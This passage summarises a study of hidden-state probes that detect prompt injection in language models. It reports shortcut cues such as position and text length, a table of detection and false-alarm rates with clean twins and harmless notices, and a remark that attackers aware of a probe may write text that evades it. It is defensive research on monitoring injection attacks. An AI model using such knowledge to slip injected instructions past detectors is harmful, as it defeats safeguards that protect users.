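High scores like these can also come from shortcuts. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the same benchmark using seven numbers describing only conversation position and text lengths. In the usual test, injections tend to appear at predictable points and make the text longer.

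For a stricter test, they compared each attack with a clean twin (the same moment in the same task without the injection) and with a harmless notice formatted like the attack. The table shows medians over six models for applications included in the probes' training data.

| Training data | AUROC, attack against clean twin | Clean twins flagged | Harmless notices flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual data | 0.87 | 80% | 98% |
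| With clean twins and harmless notices added | 0.98 | 17% | 11% |

False alarms also stayed low in new applications, but the number of attacks the probe caught there depended on the model and the threshold. An attacker who knows about such a probe may be able to write text that avoids detection, so these scores don't measure security against deliberate evasion.

Kale and Vishwanath also trained a simple classifier on the words of the outside text, with no access to the model. Given the same improved training data, it distinguished attacks from their clean twins at least as well as the hidden-state probe. The probe had advantages elsewhere, such as catching attacks that had no special formatting. But on this comparison, the probe's success could come from the words the model had read, so it is not evidence that the model had changed its task.
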